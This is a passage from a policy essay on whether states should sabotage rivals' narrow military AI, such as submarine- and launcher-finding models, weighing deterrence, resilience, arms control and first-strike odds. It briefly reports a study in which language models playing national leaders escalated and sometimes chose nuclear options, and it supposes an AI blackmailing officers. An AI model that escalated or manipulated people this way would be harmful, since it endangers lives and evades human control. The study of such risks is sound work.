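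Few navies would welcome this. A narrow system's size is also a poor guide to its danger, because a small model that finds missile submarines could do more harm than a huge one that schedules repairs. The thresholds make more sense for the treaty's purpose of stopping general AI, which has so far required very large training runs.

Most military AI would be exempt from sabotage threats if it were judged by what it does. Software for logistics, translation, drone navigation or network defense could give its owner a real advantage, but rivals could tolerate that advantage and the owner could control the software. The same is probably true of a system that finds ordinary warships, or one that makes submarines somewhat easier to track without endangering the whole submarine force.

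The doubtful cases include systems that could expose missile submarines or mobile launchers reliably enough to prevent retaliation, and missile defences that could stop whatever survived a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja's first argument would count against exempting them, even though they involve no recursion and little risk of losing control. Systems for designing pathogens are also doubtful, as are highly capable hacking systems, which might disable nuclear forces and might spread beyond their targets.

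Another problem is that several narrow tools may share one general model. MIRI points out that frontier abilities tend to advance together, so a model built to be the best at programming will probably also be better at AI research, and perhaps at hacking. If a defence ministry adapts such a model for hacking, translation and logistics, the translation and logistics tools would be exempt on their own, but the underlying model might not be. A rival that sabotaged the model to stop a recursion would damage the exempt tools too, and the ministry might conclude that the exemption had never meant much.

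## The case for resilience and restraint instead of sabotage

A government that exempts narrow projects must distinguish them from general ones, which may be difficult when one model serves both purposes. The third position avoids this problem by giving up the threat of sabotage altogether in favour of resilience and restraint. Its supporters write mostly about AGI and superintelligence, but some of their arguments work better for a submarine-finding model.

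### The RAND objections to sabotage

Rehman and colleagues published their RAND commentary in March 2025, the same month as *Superintelligence Strategy*, and Mazarr has since restated its main objections. One is that the threat is not credible, because an attacker would have to hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other country, and neither the United States nor China could do that without nuclear weapons. Another is that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious threshold for when to attack. Each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia" and could easily misread what it saw.

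The objection about the number of targets is weaker for narrow projects. A submarine-finding project might occupy one laboratory and a few servers, so an attacker who found it could probably damage it without a large campaign. But the lack of a threshold for sabotage may be an even bigger problem for narrow projects, because detection tends to improve gradually. If a navy can hear a certain submarine at 10 kilometres this year, 15 next year and 25 the year after, it is hard to say which improvement would justify sabotage. The rival would also have to learn these figures, which navies keep secret.

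According to the commentary, the threat also probably wouldn't deter anyone. Halting a project "would entail essentially the same costs" as suffering an attack (quoted in Hendrycks and Khoja), since the state loses the program either way. If sabotage works four times out of five, a government that carries on still has a one-in-five chance of getting the system, while one that gives up has none. A government will therefore carry on unless the attempt costs more than that chance is worth. Narrow projects are often cheap, so the threat may deter them even less.

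Mazarr adds that a state which reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could then prevent the attack. An AI that only detects submarines would not give its owner this protection. Rivals could still interfere with it after it entered service, for example by feeding it false sounds, so they would have less reason to rush to sabotage it during development.

### Resilient Equilibrium and Rideout

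Mazarr calls his alternative Resilient Equilibrium. He expects superintelligence to emerge through a thousand small steps, and unevenly across fields. Many of its benefits would take years to arrive, because people would still have to validate discoveries and manufacture products. If he is right, there would be no single moment when one state could dominate the others, and no obvious time to launch a preventive attack.

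Mazarr would have the United States combine the mutual pledges not to attack AI projects with restraint in using new capabilities, more intelligence gathering on foreign AI programs, and enough continued investment in AI that it never fell decisively behind. The main part of his proposal is resilience, which means dispersing, concealing and duplicating AI facilities, protecting critical infrastructure, and practising operating with damaged systems. He also wants any attacker to expect retaliation, as in the Cold War.

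Uneven progress is less reassuring to someone who fears a narrow system. Mazarr argues that no state will gain an absolute advantage, because each will be ahead in some fields and not in others. But Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, and leading the world in biology would be little comfort if a rival could find those submarines. Mazarr accepts that leaders might turn to violence if a single threshold threatened them with strategic defeat. However, he thinks weapons that could disarm another country are a fairly small danger, and Fearon also expects nuclear deterrence to survive AGI.

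The Rideout strategy also relies on resilience, but puts more emphasis on countering an opponent's AI-enabled weapons as they change. Its name recalls nuclear strategy, in which a country "rides out" an attack by absorbing it and keeping the ability to retaliate. Frelinger and Mueller want the country to avoid disaster whatever course the race to AGI takes, and to keep its leaders' options open afterwards. They do not offer a plan for winning the race or slowing it down.

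This applies to narrow threats with almost no adjustment. A decoy that fools an enemy's sonar is equally useful whether a small naval team or a superintelligence designed the sonar. Resilience might also make falling behind less frightening. RAND has argued that, in some plausible intermediate scenarios, even a modest advantage in resilience and risk management could let a country that lost the race to advanced AI pull ahead later. A government that believed this would have less reason to sabotage a rival that was ahead.

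### Protecting, threatening and reassuring

In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller gives three ways the owner can avert an attack: "protect and preempt", "threaten and respond", and "reassure and reward".

The owner pays for most protection in advance, even if no attack comes, and an attacker can pick whichever weak point remains. Mueller notes that hardening a data centre against missiles is very different from hardening software against hackers or an employee against bribery. For a submarine-detection program, missiles are probably the smallest worry. The navy would need copies of its sonar recordings at several bases, a reliable way to detect whether anyone had altered them, and enough trained people to keep working if it lost any one of them. It could not easily guard microphones on the seabed, so it would need spares.

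These measures make the project harder to keep secret. Every extra copy of the data gives a thief another chance to steal it, and a rival that steals the model can learn how to hide from it. A navy that cares mainly about keeping the project running should make more copies than one that cares mainly about keeping its methods secret.

The "preempt" half of Mueller's first approach is harder to reconcile with restraint because a state could protect its project by destroying a rival's means of attacking it, perhaps before the rival had finished developing them. That would be a form of preventive sabotage, and Mueller warns that it could trigger a major war. Anyone who wants states to renounce sabotage has to exclude this option.

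Threats of retaliation may also fail to deter sabotage. A hacker who breaks into a sonar laboratory does not put an army at risk, so any punishment has to fall on the attacking country. Retaliating in kind may not be enough, because a state that is losing the race might accept what Mueller describes as trading its rook for the opponent's queen. A state with the world's best submarine finder would lose far more from an exchange of sabotage than a state with a mediocre one. The leading state could threaten something worse, but few governments would believe that it would launch missiles over corrupted recordings. To retaliate at all, it would also have to know who had corrupted them.

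Mueller mentions that a state can make its threats more believable by placing likely targets near civilians, so that an attack seems more likely to escalate. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend the opposite for data centres. Placing the sonar laboratory near civilians might discourage an air raid, but it would do very little against a hacker, and it would endanger people to protect a project that saboteurs could still ruin quietly.

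Reassurance makes it more tolerable for a rival not to attack. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as an example of what happens without it, when the country's leaders started a disastrous war out of strategic desperation. He suggests that the United States and China could develop some AI jointly, be more open about their intentions, or even deliberately leave their AI infrastructure exposed to attack. Exposed infrastructure would not reassure anyone about an AI that finds submarines, because the owner could keep a hidden copy.

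A limit on how the navy uses the system seems more promising. For instance, two navies could each agree to keep their ships and sensors out of an area where the other's missile submarines patrol. Arms control specialists discussed such sanctuaries during the Cold War. This fits Mueller's advice that rewards work best when they are ongoing and depend on good behaviour, since either navy could resume hunting if the other did. It also relies on actions, which he expects rivals to trust more than words. However, everyone would know roughly where the submarines were, and a satellite could search the sanctuary without entering it.

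These approaches can conflict. A state cannot both harden a project and leave it vulnerable to reassure a rival, and sharing technology may help the rival attack. Mueller finds fewer drawbacks in better ways to trace covert attacks and in most kinds of resilience. For example, backing up the navy's recordings doesn't threaten anyone.

### Hiding from the submarine finder

A state that fears a rival's submarine-finding AI can fit its submarines with quieter machinery, send them by different routes, keep them in noisy waters, or release decoys that sound like them. None of this requires finding the rival's laboratory or committing an act of war. These changes would also work against every copy of the model, and perhaps against another country's model that relied on the same clues, whereas sabotage would stop only the project it hit.

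Even modest changes can matter a great deal, because an attacker who wants to escape retaliation has to find every submarine. Suppose a country has n submarines at sea and no other nuclear weapons, and a rival finds each submarine with probability f, independently of the others. If finding a submarine means destroying it, a first strike succeeds with probability

$$\pi = f^n$$

With five submarines and f = 0.9, π is 0.59. If the attacker would lose 100 from retaliation and 1 from striking, as in the earlier illustration, a strike is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than about 71. If decoys and new routes reduce f to 0.6, π falls to 0.08 and the threshold rises to about 1,200. Sending a sixth submarine to sea while f stays at 0.9 would raise the threshold only to about 90.

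The assumption of independence is optimistic, though. If all the submarines have the same type of noisy pump and the model has learned to detect it, the rival may find either all of them or none. In that case π stays at 0.9 however many submarines the country has, so the country urgently needs to replace the pumps.

AI could also help states hide their forces. Lonergan, who thinks there is a lot of hype about how AI will transform deterrence, cites Edward Geist's argument that AI may improve military deception. It could act as a "fog of war machine" rather than reveal everything on the battlefield. For example, a navy might use one model to design decoys that fool another navy's model. If the decoys worked, AI would make a nuclear first strike less attractive.

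Lonergan does not claim to know which side would win, and she argues that AI has no single effect on deterrence because militaries use it in many ways, each of which can strengthen or weaken deterrence. Faster weapons make a threat of punishment more credible, but they also make the punishment harder to halt, so a promise of restraint is less convincing. More accurate information could prevent wars that start from a misunderstanding. A submarine finder might calm a crisis by showing that the enemy's submarines were on routine patrol, or make it worse by showing where to aim. This uncertainty is a reason for caution about sabotage, because the attacker would accept a definite risk to stop a system whose effects nobody can predict.

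The state may also be unable to adapt in time. It can change its submarines' routes quickly, but developing a new class of submarine can take more than a decade. It may not know what to change until it learns which signals the rival's model detects, which is one reason Mazarr's emphasis on intelligence makes sense for narrow threats.

Some adaptations are themselves dangerous. Fearon, in Kreps and colleagues, warns that AGI might drive states to make costly or dangerous changes in how they deploy and control nuclear weapons. A government that expected to lose its submarines early in a war might let their captains fire without further orders. Delegating launch authority in this way could easily be worse than trying to corrupt the rival's data. The case for resilience is strongest when the available countermeasures, such as decoys, do not make an accidental launch more likely.

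### Arms control for particular uses

States could also agree to limit the most dangerous military uses of AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* supports such limits and cites some evidence of why states might want them. In a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, five language models played national leaders in a simulation where they could negotiate over trade, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. A 2025 study of 12 newer models found similar problems.

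A state has a selfish reason to keep a model like that away from nuclear launch decisions, so it might accept a limit even if it did not fully trust the other side. A submarine finder is a harder case, because each navy would like to have one without its rival having one too. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both countries. That argument applies less well to narrow systems, because a navy that builds a better sonar model runs little risk of losing control of it and so has one less reason to hold back.

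Any limit also needs a way to check compliance. Inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles measured neutrons to distinguish the Soviet SS-20, which the treaty banned, from the SS-25, which it allowed and which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that no comparable test exists for AI. Researchers can examine a model's inner workings, but not well enough to convince every expert that it is harmless.

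The paper therefore suggests it may be too early for AI arms control, and discusses confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness instead of agreed limits. For instance, two navies could announce large sonar trials in advance and talk regularly about which deployments they would find threatening. However, the paper does not reject sabotage, and calls MAIM a prominent example of arms control for military AI.

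The nuclear test-ban talks suggest another way around the problem. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how, in early 1963, the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviet Union would accept only three. Later that year they banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could monitor from a distance, but did not ban underground tests. Navies could likewise restrict visible activities, such as laying sensors near each other's submarine bases, without trying to inspect software. Vaynman and Volpe propose a broader arrangement, in which leading states and companies would make military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI.

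### The reply from MAIM's defenders

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the danger of early attacks comes from the race itself, not from MAIM. They point to countries with weak AI programs, such as Russia, which might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Clear warnings and limited steps would at least give each side a chance to understand what the other would not tolerate.

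Their warning against heavy fortification also counts against Mazarr's plan to harden and conceal AI facilities, since they expect an opaque, hardened race to cause panic. They think the threat has some use even if a determined rival carries on anyway, because the rival would still have to divert money from research to security.

They also argue that inspection needs a threat behind it. Wary states are unlikely to accept a voluntary halt unless they can detect and stop violations, and they will not hurry to build an inspection system without a strong reason. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that mutual sabotage would work, but they describe how such a threat could lead to an agreement. If China made the threat convincingly and the United States preferred conceding some AI development to fighting a war, the United States might negotiate a slowdown for both countries.

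The argument about the race is much less persuasive for narrow projects because it assumes that states will be under heavy pressure to attack regardless of what anyone advises. That may be true of superintelligence, but a navy that can answer a rival's better sonar with better decoys is under far less pressure. If it would otherwise have left the sonar project alone, a policy of sabotage creates a new danger.

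Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that an inspection agreement needs some penalty for cheating, but the penalty need not be sabotage. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections under the 1987 missile treaty without threatening to wreck each other's factories. Each knew that if it cheated, the other could leave the treaty and start building missiles again. Two navies with a sanctuary agreement could rely on the same kind of penalty, as long as each had time to respond. A country whose only nuclear weapons were on submarines that a rival could already find might not have that time.

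## Could narrow AI endanger nuclear retaliation?

A state that expected to lose its ability to retaliate would have the strongest reason to attack a rival's narrow AI project. Specialists disagree about whether AI could put a well-armed state in that position. Lieber and Press (2017) argue in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* that better sensors and more accurate weapons are making nuclear forces steadily easier to destroy. Fearon and RAND researcher Edward Geist think a carefully protected force would survive even against very advanced AI.

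In the Foreign Affairs essay *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence*, Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025) describe three ways to defeat a second-strike force. An attacker could find and destroy the weapons before launch, disable the networks that carry the order to retaliate, or shoot down the missiles in flight. They conclude that nuclear deterrence will probably hold, and worry more about what frightened governments might do to protect their forces.

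Missiles in fixed silos are already vulnerable without AI. Lieber and Press estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017. Rival states know where the silos are, so a detection system adds little. Detection matters far more for submarines and mobile launchers, which survive by hiding.

### Submarines

Seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals, so navies search for submarines mainly by sound. Only low-frequency sound travels far, and the ocean distorts it. Engineers are also making submarines quieter, and shipping is adding to the background noise. In a March 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy said that nuclear submarines are so hard to hear that they sometimes collide underwater.

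The size of the ocean makes false alarms a serious problem. Suppose a navy searches 20 million square miles for six submarines, and its sensors give a false alarm in one square mile out of 10,000. It will get about 2,000 false alarms. Even if the sensors detect all six submarines, 99.7% of the alarms will be false.

AI could help by combining data from sensors such as sonar, radar satellites and instruments that detect how a steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field. If two sensors each give a false alarm in one square mile out of 10,000, and their errors are unrelated, both will give a false alarm in the same square mile only once in 100 million. Across 20 million square miles, the navy could then expect 0.2 false contacts instead of 2,000. But if each sensor detects 90% of submarines, requiring both to detect each one lowers the chance of finding all six from 53% to 28%. A good model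 would reduce this trade-off, but not remove it, by weighing the evidence from each sensor instead of requiring both to detect a submarine.

AI cannot find a submarine from sensor data that contain no trace of it. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, examine the claim that radar satellites could find submarines from the waves they leave on the surface. A fast submarine in shallow water raises waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which a satellite might detect if its operators already knew where to look. When the satellite scans a large area, its resolution is about ten times worse. A submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres leaves no detectable surface waves, so its captain can avoid detection by this method by travelling deep and slowly.

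Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, is more worried. He says satellites that measure depth with laser pulses could also help find submarines, revealing even a stationary one within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine. Winter-Levy doubts that drones could do this, because a navy would need an enormous number of them, and most have little endurance and can't communicate far without being detected. Pimpale expects AI-assisted research to improve the drones.

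In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy cited a recent paper in which Tom Stefanick concludes that missile submarines will probably remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond. Outside experts have been wrong about submarines before, so public assessments like this deserve some caution.

### How the United States tracked Soviet submarines

The US Navy reliably tracked missile submarines during the Cold War, when many civilian analysts thought nobody could. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) describes how the Navy did it.

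Early Soviet submarines carried short-range missiles, so they had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom to threaten the United States. The US Navy listened for them with a network of seabed microphones called SOSUS. At a certain depth, sound waves bend back and forth within a layer of water and can travel hundreds of miles without losing much clarity, so the navy could use SOSUS to find a submarine's rough position. It then sent aircraft and quiet American submarines to the area. An American submarine might follow a Soviet one for its whole patrol. In 1970 alone, American submarines collided with Soviet submarines they were following at least three times. According to Lieber and Press, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea during some periods.

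In the 1970s the Soviet Union introduced Delta-class submarines, whose missiles could reach the United States from waters near home. Soviet warships could guard the submarines there, and the water was too shallow for SOSUS to detect them from far away. The Americans responded with ships that towed long sonar arrays and with portable networks of microphones. They also reportedly tapped Soviet naval cables. The Soviets learned about American capabilities from a spy ring inside the US Navy. Long and Green describe the Soviets responding with spying, better missiles and safer patrol areas, but not with an attack on the tracking program.

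This is the closest precedent for a submarine-finding AI, and it suggests that a state can tolerate a frightening detection system while it adapts. But the Soviet Union had hundreds of missiles on land, so losing its submarines would not have disarmed it. It took years to field the new class. Britain, whose nuclear weapons are all on submarines, would have less reason to be patient.

### Mobile launchers

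Russia and China put some of their missiles on large trucks, which can hide in tunnels, under bridges or beneath netting and then drive somewhere else. An attacker has to find each truck and hit it before it moves too far.

How far a launcher can move between satellite photographs depends partly on how often satellites pass overhead. Fetter and Sankaran report that Planet, a commercial satellite company, can photograph a given place about six times a day and plans to increase this to 30. That would cut the average gap between photographs from about four hours to 48 minutes. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could get 160 kilometres away in four hours, but only 32 kilometres away in 48 minutes. The area to search grows with the square of the distance, so the more frequent photographs would shrink it 25-fold. If the launcher drove twice as fast, the area would quadruple.

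Even if an attacker locates a mobile launcher perfectly, the launcher can move while the missile is in flight. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia or China, and in that time the launcher could move 20 kilometres. Pimpale points out that a submarine firing on a low trajectory could hit a target 2,000 kilometres away in ten minutes. That would reduce the area where the launcher could be to about a ninth, which the attacker might be able to cover with several nuclear warheads.

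Ordinary satellite photographs also require daylight and fairly clear skies, which occur together over land only about 30% of the time. Fetter and Sankaran checked a year of weather at two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, and found that a satellite could have seen all four at once less than 1% of the time.

Radar works at night and through cloud, but it has been very expensive. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system of 21 radar satellites would cost $66–95 billion to build and run for 20 years. The system would produce one-metre images of a given area 20–40% of the time. Reaching 75% would take 88 satellites, with each additional satellite costing about $1 billion. Commercial radar satellites now cost only $5–10 million, but each surveys roughly a hundredth as much ground. By this crude comparison, matching the 88 large satellites would take about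 8,800 small ones and cost $44–88 billion, so continuous tracking is still expensive.

Pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could automate most of the design, testing and paperwork behind military hardware and cut its cost tenfold. The 8,800 satellites would then cost $4–9 billion, and the state with the best AI could build them faster than its rival could build countermeasures. However, this argument is about general AI, since a model that only recognises missile launchers in radar images does not make satellites cheaper.

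A narrow model could still get more out of the images and intercepted signals that a state already collects. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States probably has more of this material than its analysts can process, and that AI might shrink the area it would need to attack by orders of magnitude. Long and Green think mobile missiles are easier to find than people assume. Soviet launchers travelled with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker, a field kitchen and guards, all of which might use radios. The SS-25, a Soviet road-mobile missile, weighed more than 100 tons with its launcher, so it could use only certain roads. Analysts who watched for long enough could learn its patterns of movement, and a narrow model could presumably learn them faster.

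Sceptics often cite the 1991 Gulf War, when American aircraft flew about 1,500 sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud missiles without confirming that they had destroyed a single launcher. Long and Green consider this a poor comparison because the Americans had not studied the Scuds' hiding places beforehand, the Iraqi crews avoided radio, and a nuclear warhead can destroy a launcher without hitting it precisely.

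But a state hiding its nuclear forces has cheap countermeasures too. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a missile launcher that looked exactly like an ordinary lorry and would have blended in with hundreds of thousands of real ones. A state could also build dummy launchers or surround each real radio with hundreds of fake ones. Fetter and Sankaran add that it might never practise all its tricks in peacetime. The peacetime images used to train a model would then contain no examples of some tricks used on the day of the attack.

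This makes it hard to say which side is gaining. Lieber and Press believe that hiding is becoming harder than ever. A letter published by the American Physical Society objected that they had not compared likely improvements in hiding and searching. Li, in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, studied whether a proposed American radar system could follow China's DF-31 missiles. He doubted that it could do so continuously if China took fairly simple countermeasures, but thought the missiles might not survive an attack by America's huge arsenal. He concluded that neither side could be fully confident, which seems about right for launchers in general.

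### Command networks

An attacker might try to block the order to fire nuclear weapons rather than destroy the weapons themselves. The American network for sending that order includes more than 150 systems, among them warning satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. Winter-Levy thinks hacking is the most likely way for AI to threaten such a network. Even a temporary failure could give an attacker more time to hunt submarines and launchers.

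Long and Green cite a claim that American intelligence once found a weakness that would have let it block the Soviet high command's orders to missile forces, submarines and aircraft. The Soviet Union apparently fixed the weakness later. An AI system that found such flaws quickly would be valuable, but its owner could never be sure that a flaw still existed.

The usual defence is an air gap, or physical separation from outside networks. Fearon, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, recommends much stricter air gaps, along with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes for messages that have to go by radio. Air gaps cannot protect everything, since submarines and trucks still have to receive orders and people still have to enter the buildings. Fearon admits he has no good answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the officers in charge, though that would require far more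 than a narrow hacking tool.

Hackers would also usually need access to the network long before the attack, and the other side might notice them and assume war was coming. The hackers could not rehearse on the real system, so they would have to practise on a copy built from whatever they knew about a very secret network.

Even if hackers completely cut off a country's leaders from its nuclear forces, those forces might still retaliate. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that the captain opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country, and it may contain an order to fire. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or the Dead Hand, to launch a response if its leaders were dead. Deep bunkers and airborne command posts provide further backups. Cutting off the leadership could therefore trigger the attack that the hackers wanted to prevent.

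### The odds of destroying everything

The earlier formula for submarines extends to a force of several kinds. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker's chance of destroying everything, $\pi$, is the product of its chances against each weapon. Take a country with six submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers. Suppose the attacker destroys each submarine with probability 0.95 and each launcher with probability 0.99, which would be an astonishing achievement. Then

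$$\pi = 0.95^{6} \times 0.99^{100} \approx 0.74 \times 0.37 \approx 0.27$$

The attacker has a 74% chance of destroying all the submarines and a 37% chance of destroying all the launchers, but only a 27% chance of destroying both groups. On average, 1.3 weapons systems survive. A surviving submarine might carry as many as 200 warheads. For a 90% chance of destroying all 106 targets, the attacker would need about a 99.9% chance of destroying each one.

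For comparison, the United States' own standard in the 1980s was the ability to destroy at least 50–75% of Soviet mobile missiles. Destroying that many might have saved many American cities, but it would have left a large force to retaliate.

An attacker must also destroy the launchers it finds. Suppose an AI system locates all 100 of a rival's launchers perfectly, but each missile has a 2% chance of failing. With one missile per launcher, the chance of destroying them all is just 13%. With two, it rises to 96%, provided the missiles' failures are independent. A narrow detection system is therefore much more dangerous if the state using it has plenty of accurate warheads.

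Missile defence could make up for a few misses, and AI might help it to predict a missile's path or tell warheads from decoys. But a defence that stops each warhead 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of stopping all ten in a group of ten, and practically no chance of stopping all 200 in a group of 200. A 50% chance of stopping all 200 would require stopping each one about 99.7% of the time. Decoys usually cost less than interceptors, and a rival can hide the data that an AI would need to recognise them. Winter-Levy said that the United States might spend around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a defence that could perhaps block North Korea's missiles, though not Russia's. Pimpale thinks AI could make tens of thousands of interceptors in space affordable, though this again depends on cheap manufacturing. A state could also go around the defence. Russia's Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo,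 seems to be partly a response to American missile defence.

### When the weapons share a weakness

The 27% figure is correct only if the submarines' fates are independent, and a shared flaw such as the noisy pump would break that independence. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model has learned to recognise a sound that all six submarines make. The attacker destroys each submarine with probability 0.99 if the model has learned the sound and 0.5 if it has not, which averages about 65%. An analyst who used that average and assumed independence would put the chance of destroying all six at 7%, when it is 29%.

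Shared failures protect the target instead. If jamming blinds the attacker's satellites, or a new decoy fools its model, the attacker may miss dozens of launchers at once. If the chance of such a failure is 10%, the attacker's chance of success cannot exceed 90%, however well the model performs otherwise.

The target can even make its launchers' fates depend on one another in a way that favours it. If the 100 launcher crews draw lots every day and the winner parks in a tunnel that no weapon can reach, an attack would destroy any particular launcher with 99% probability but could never destroy all of them. With the same individual odds as before, the chance of eliminating the whole force of 106 could therefore lie anywhere between zero and 95%. In the earlier illustration, where retaliation costs the attacker 100 and striking costs 1, a 27% chance of success justifies a strike only if the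 prize is worth more than about 275, while at 95% a prize worth a little over 6 is enough.

Command networks are another shared weakness, because a single failure could cut off every submarine and launcher from its orders. States therefore have good reason to use several kinds of nuclear weapon with separate communications, so that no single discovery threatens them all.

### Would an attacker trust the system?

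Fearon mainly argues that an attacker could not know how likely a disarming strike was to succeed. The strike would depend on thousands of sensors, missiles, computers and people all working at the same time, and nobody could test it beforehand. An AI could simulate the attack, but the simulation would rely on guesses about what the opponent keeps secret. Fearon defines AGI broadly enough to include today's machine learning, so his argument also covers narrow systems.

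Geist goes further in his 2023 book Deterrence Under Uncertainty. According to Fearon's summary, Geist uses theoretical computer science to argue that combining the sensor data needed for a perfect first strike may be computationally intractable, even for a quantum computer. Decoys make the problem harder. Winter-Levy is not sure he would make so strong a claim.

Geist's claim is hard to rely on by itself. Computers often find good approximate solutions to problems that they cannot solve exactly in every case, and an AI system might find most of a country's launchers this way. That may not be enough for an attacker that has to find all of them, so the claim is more convincing about a strike that must destroy every launcher than about one that only needs to destroy most of them.

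How much an imperfect system for finding submarines matters depends on how much retaliation a leader would accept. Many academics think that even a tenth of Russia's or China's arsenal would do unbearable damage, so destroying the rest achieves little. The US government has long taken a different view, known as damage limitation, that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Someone who takes that view might find such a system quite useful.

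Lalwani asked whether a president would trust an AI system's purported locations for every Chinese nuclear weapon enough to risk the country by acting on them. That seems unlikely in peacetime but might be less so in a crisis. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that leaders under stress may trust a machine's analysis over their own judgement, even though AI output often sounds confident when it is wrong. Fearon thinks a planned strike is less likely than one launched because each side fears the other will strike first.

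### How much certainty does the other side need?

The state that owns the weapons might be frightened long before its rival is ready to strike. A 27% chance of success would discourage almost any attacker, but few governments would be comfortable with a 27% chance of losing their entire deterrent. Even a 5% chance might alarm them. So even without the exaggerated beliefs that Mueller warns about, a state may fear an attack that its rival is not yet capable of carrying out reliably.

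China's experience suggests that such fear is not inevitable. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu (2020) modelled first strikes against China by the Soviet Union in 1984 and by the United States in 2000 and 2010, and found that China's ability to retaliate was far from assured in each case. Wu concludes that China has set a very low standard for effective deterrence. In *Certainty of Uncertainty*, he says this policy is based on "first strike uncertainty", which requires only that an attacker never be confident of destroying China's whole nuclear arsenal. By that standard, an attacker with a 27% chance of success is still deterred.

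China may have become less relaxed since then. According to the Arms Control Association, it has added 350 launchers to its land-based force by building new missile fields and adding silos at older ones, and an American estimate puts its total warheads in the low 600s. The expansion may have other motives, but it makes Wu's results for 2010 a poor guide to China's position today. Those results are more relevant to other countries with small arsenals. Lieber and Press expect such countries to struggle to protect their weapons, but they expect the strongest powers to remain able to do so.

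### What a threatened state would do

A government that feared a rival's detection system could disperse and hide its forces, build more weapons, prepare to launch on warning, or attack the program. It would most likely disperse and hide its forces first, because submarines can change their routes and launchers can leave their bases within days.

Building more weapons takes years. Pimpale calls it the most straightforward response, but thinks it would fail in the long run against a rival whose AI made each interceptor or missile much cheaper than the weapon it had to destroy. This is less of a worry if the rival's AI is narrow. If it is only better at finding launchers, for example, 100 extra launchers still force the rival to find 100 more targets and supply the missiles to destroy them.

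Launch on warning means firing when sensors report incoming missiles, before any of them land. It could restore a state's ability to retaliate almost immediately, even if the rival knew the location of every launcher. Long and Green note that the Soviet Union once needed several hours to launch its missiles but later became able to launch them within minutes in a crisis. Launch on warning is tempting for a government that is short of time, but it is probably the most dangerous response, because a false alarm could start a nuclear war. Submarine missiles that arrive in ten minutes would leave less time to check whether an alarm was real.

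Winter-Levy and Lalwani worry about several such changes, including giving launcher crews more authority to fire and requiring fewer steps before a launch. Driving launchers faster would also make accidents more likely. Horowitz (2026) argues that nuclear states with more confidence in their second-strike forces are less likely to use AI in ways that speed up escalation. If he is right, a system that finds submarines could make its owner less safe by encouraging the other side to automate. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, likewise predicts that states will take large risks to preserve their ability to strike if AGI threatens it.

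An open attack on the program would probably come last, since it risks war with a nuclear-armed state and may leave copies of the model intact. The Soviet example supports this, though it is only one case. Quiet sabotage could come much earlier, alongside espionage and dispersal. Pimpale's examples include poisoning the rival's data and disrupting its supply chain, and he argues that such measures work only before the rival's lead becomes overwhelming. A state that first waited to see whether its decoys worked might miss its chance to sabotage a superintelligence project. It could try safer measures first against a launcher-finding model, because decoys could still fool that model after deployment.

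The biggest exception is a sudden breakthrough against a country that depends on one kind of weapon. Winter-Levy thinks the danger depends on whether a rival's AI improves faster than the threatened state can adapt, which could open a temporary "window of vulnerability". Covering the seabed with sensors would take years and give other states plenty of warning, but better software for analysing existing sonar recordings might open such a window without any visible sign. Other states might then have to decide what to do based on a rumour.

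## Can a rival identify a dangerous narrow project?

A government that hears a rumour of a dangerous narrow AI project will ask its intelligence services to check it. They have a good chance of finding a giant data centre, but a narrow project may not need one. A navy could train a submarine-finding model on a few dozen chips in an ordinary office building, and a spy who found the building would still have to learn what the people inside were doing.

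### What a giant data centre gives away

Large AI data centres are hard to hide because they produce so much heat. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how the research group Epoch AI counts cooling units and fans in satellite photographs to estimate a site's power use and, roughly, its computing capacity. Analysts can check the result against other evidence. At Colossus 2, a site in Memphis, Epoch AI estimated the available power at about 850 megawatts based on the cooling equipment and 900 based on the generating equipment, which fitted what the owner had told investors. The approach also works abroad. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia at 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

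However, a data center's size does not reveal its purpose. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) estimates that a Google site in Nebraska cost $9 billion, draws 237 megawatts and has the computing power of 199,000 Nvidia H100 chips. But it marks as "speculative" the suggestion that Google DeepMind uses the site. If outsiders can't be sure which part of Google uses the site, they are unlikely to notice that 200 of its chips are training a sonar model.

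### How little computing a narrow system needs

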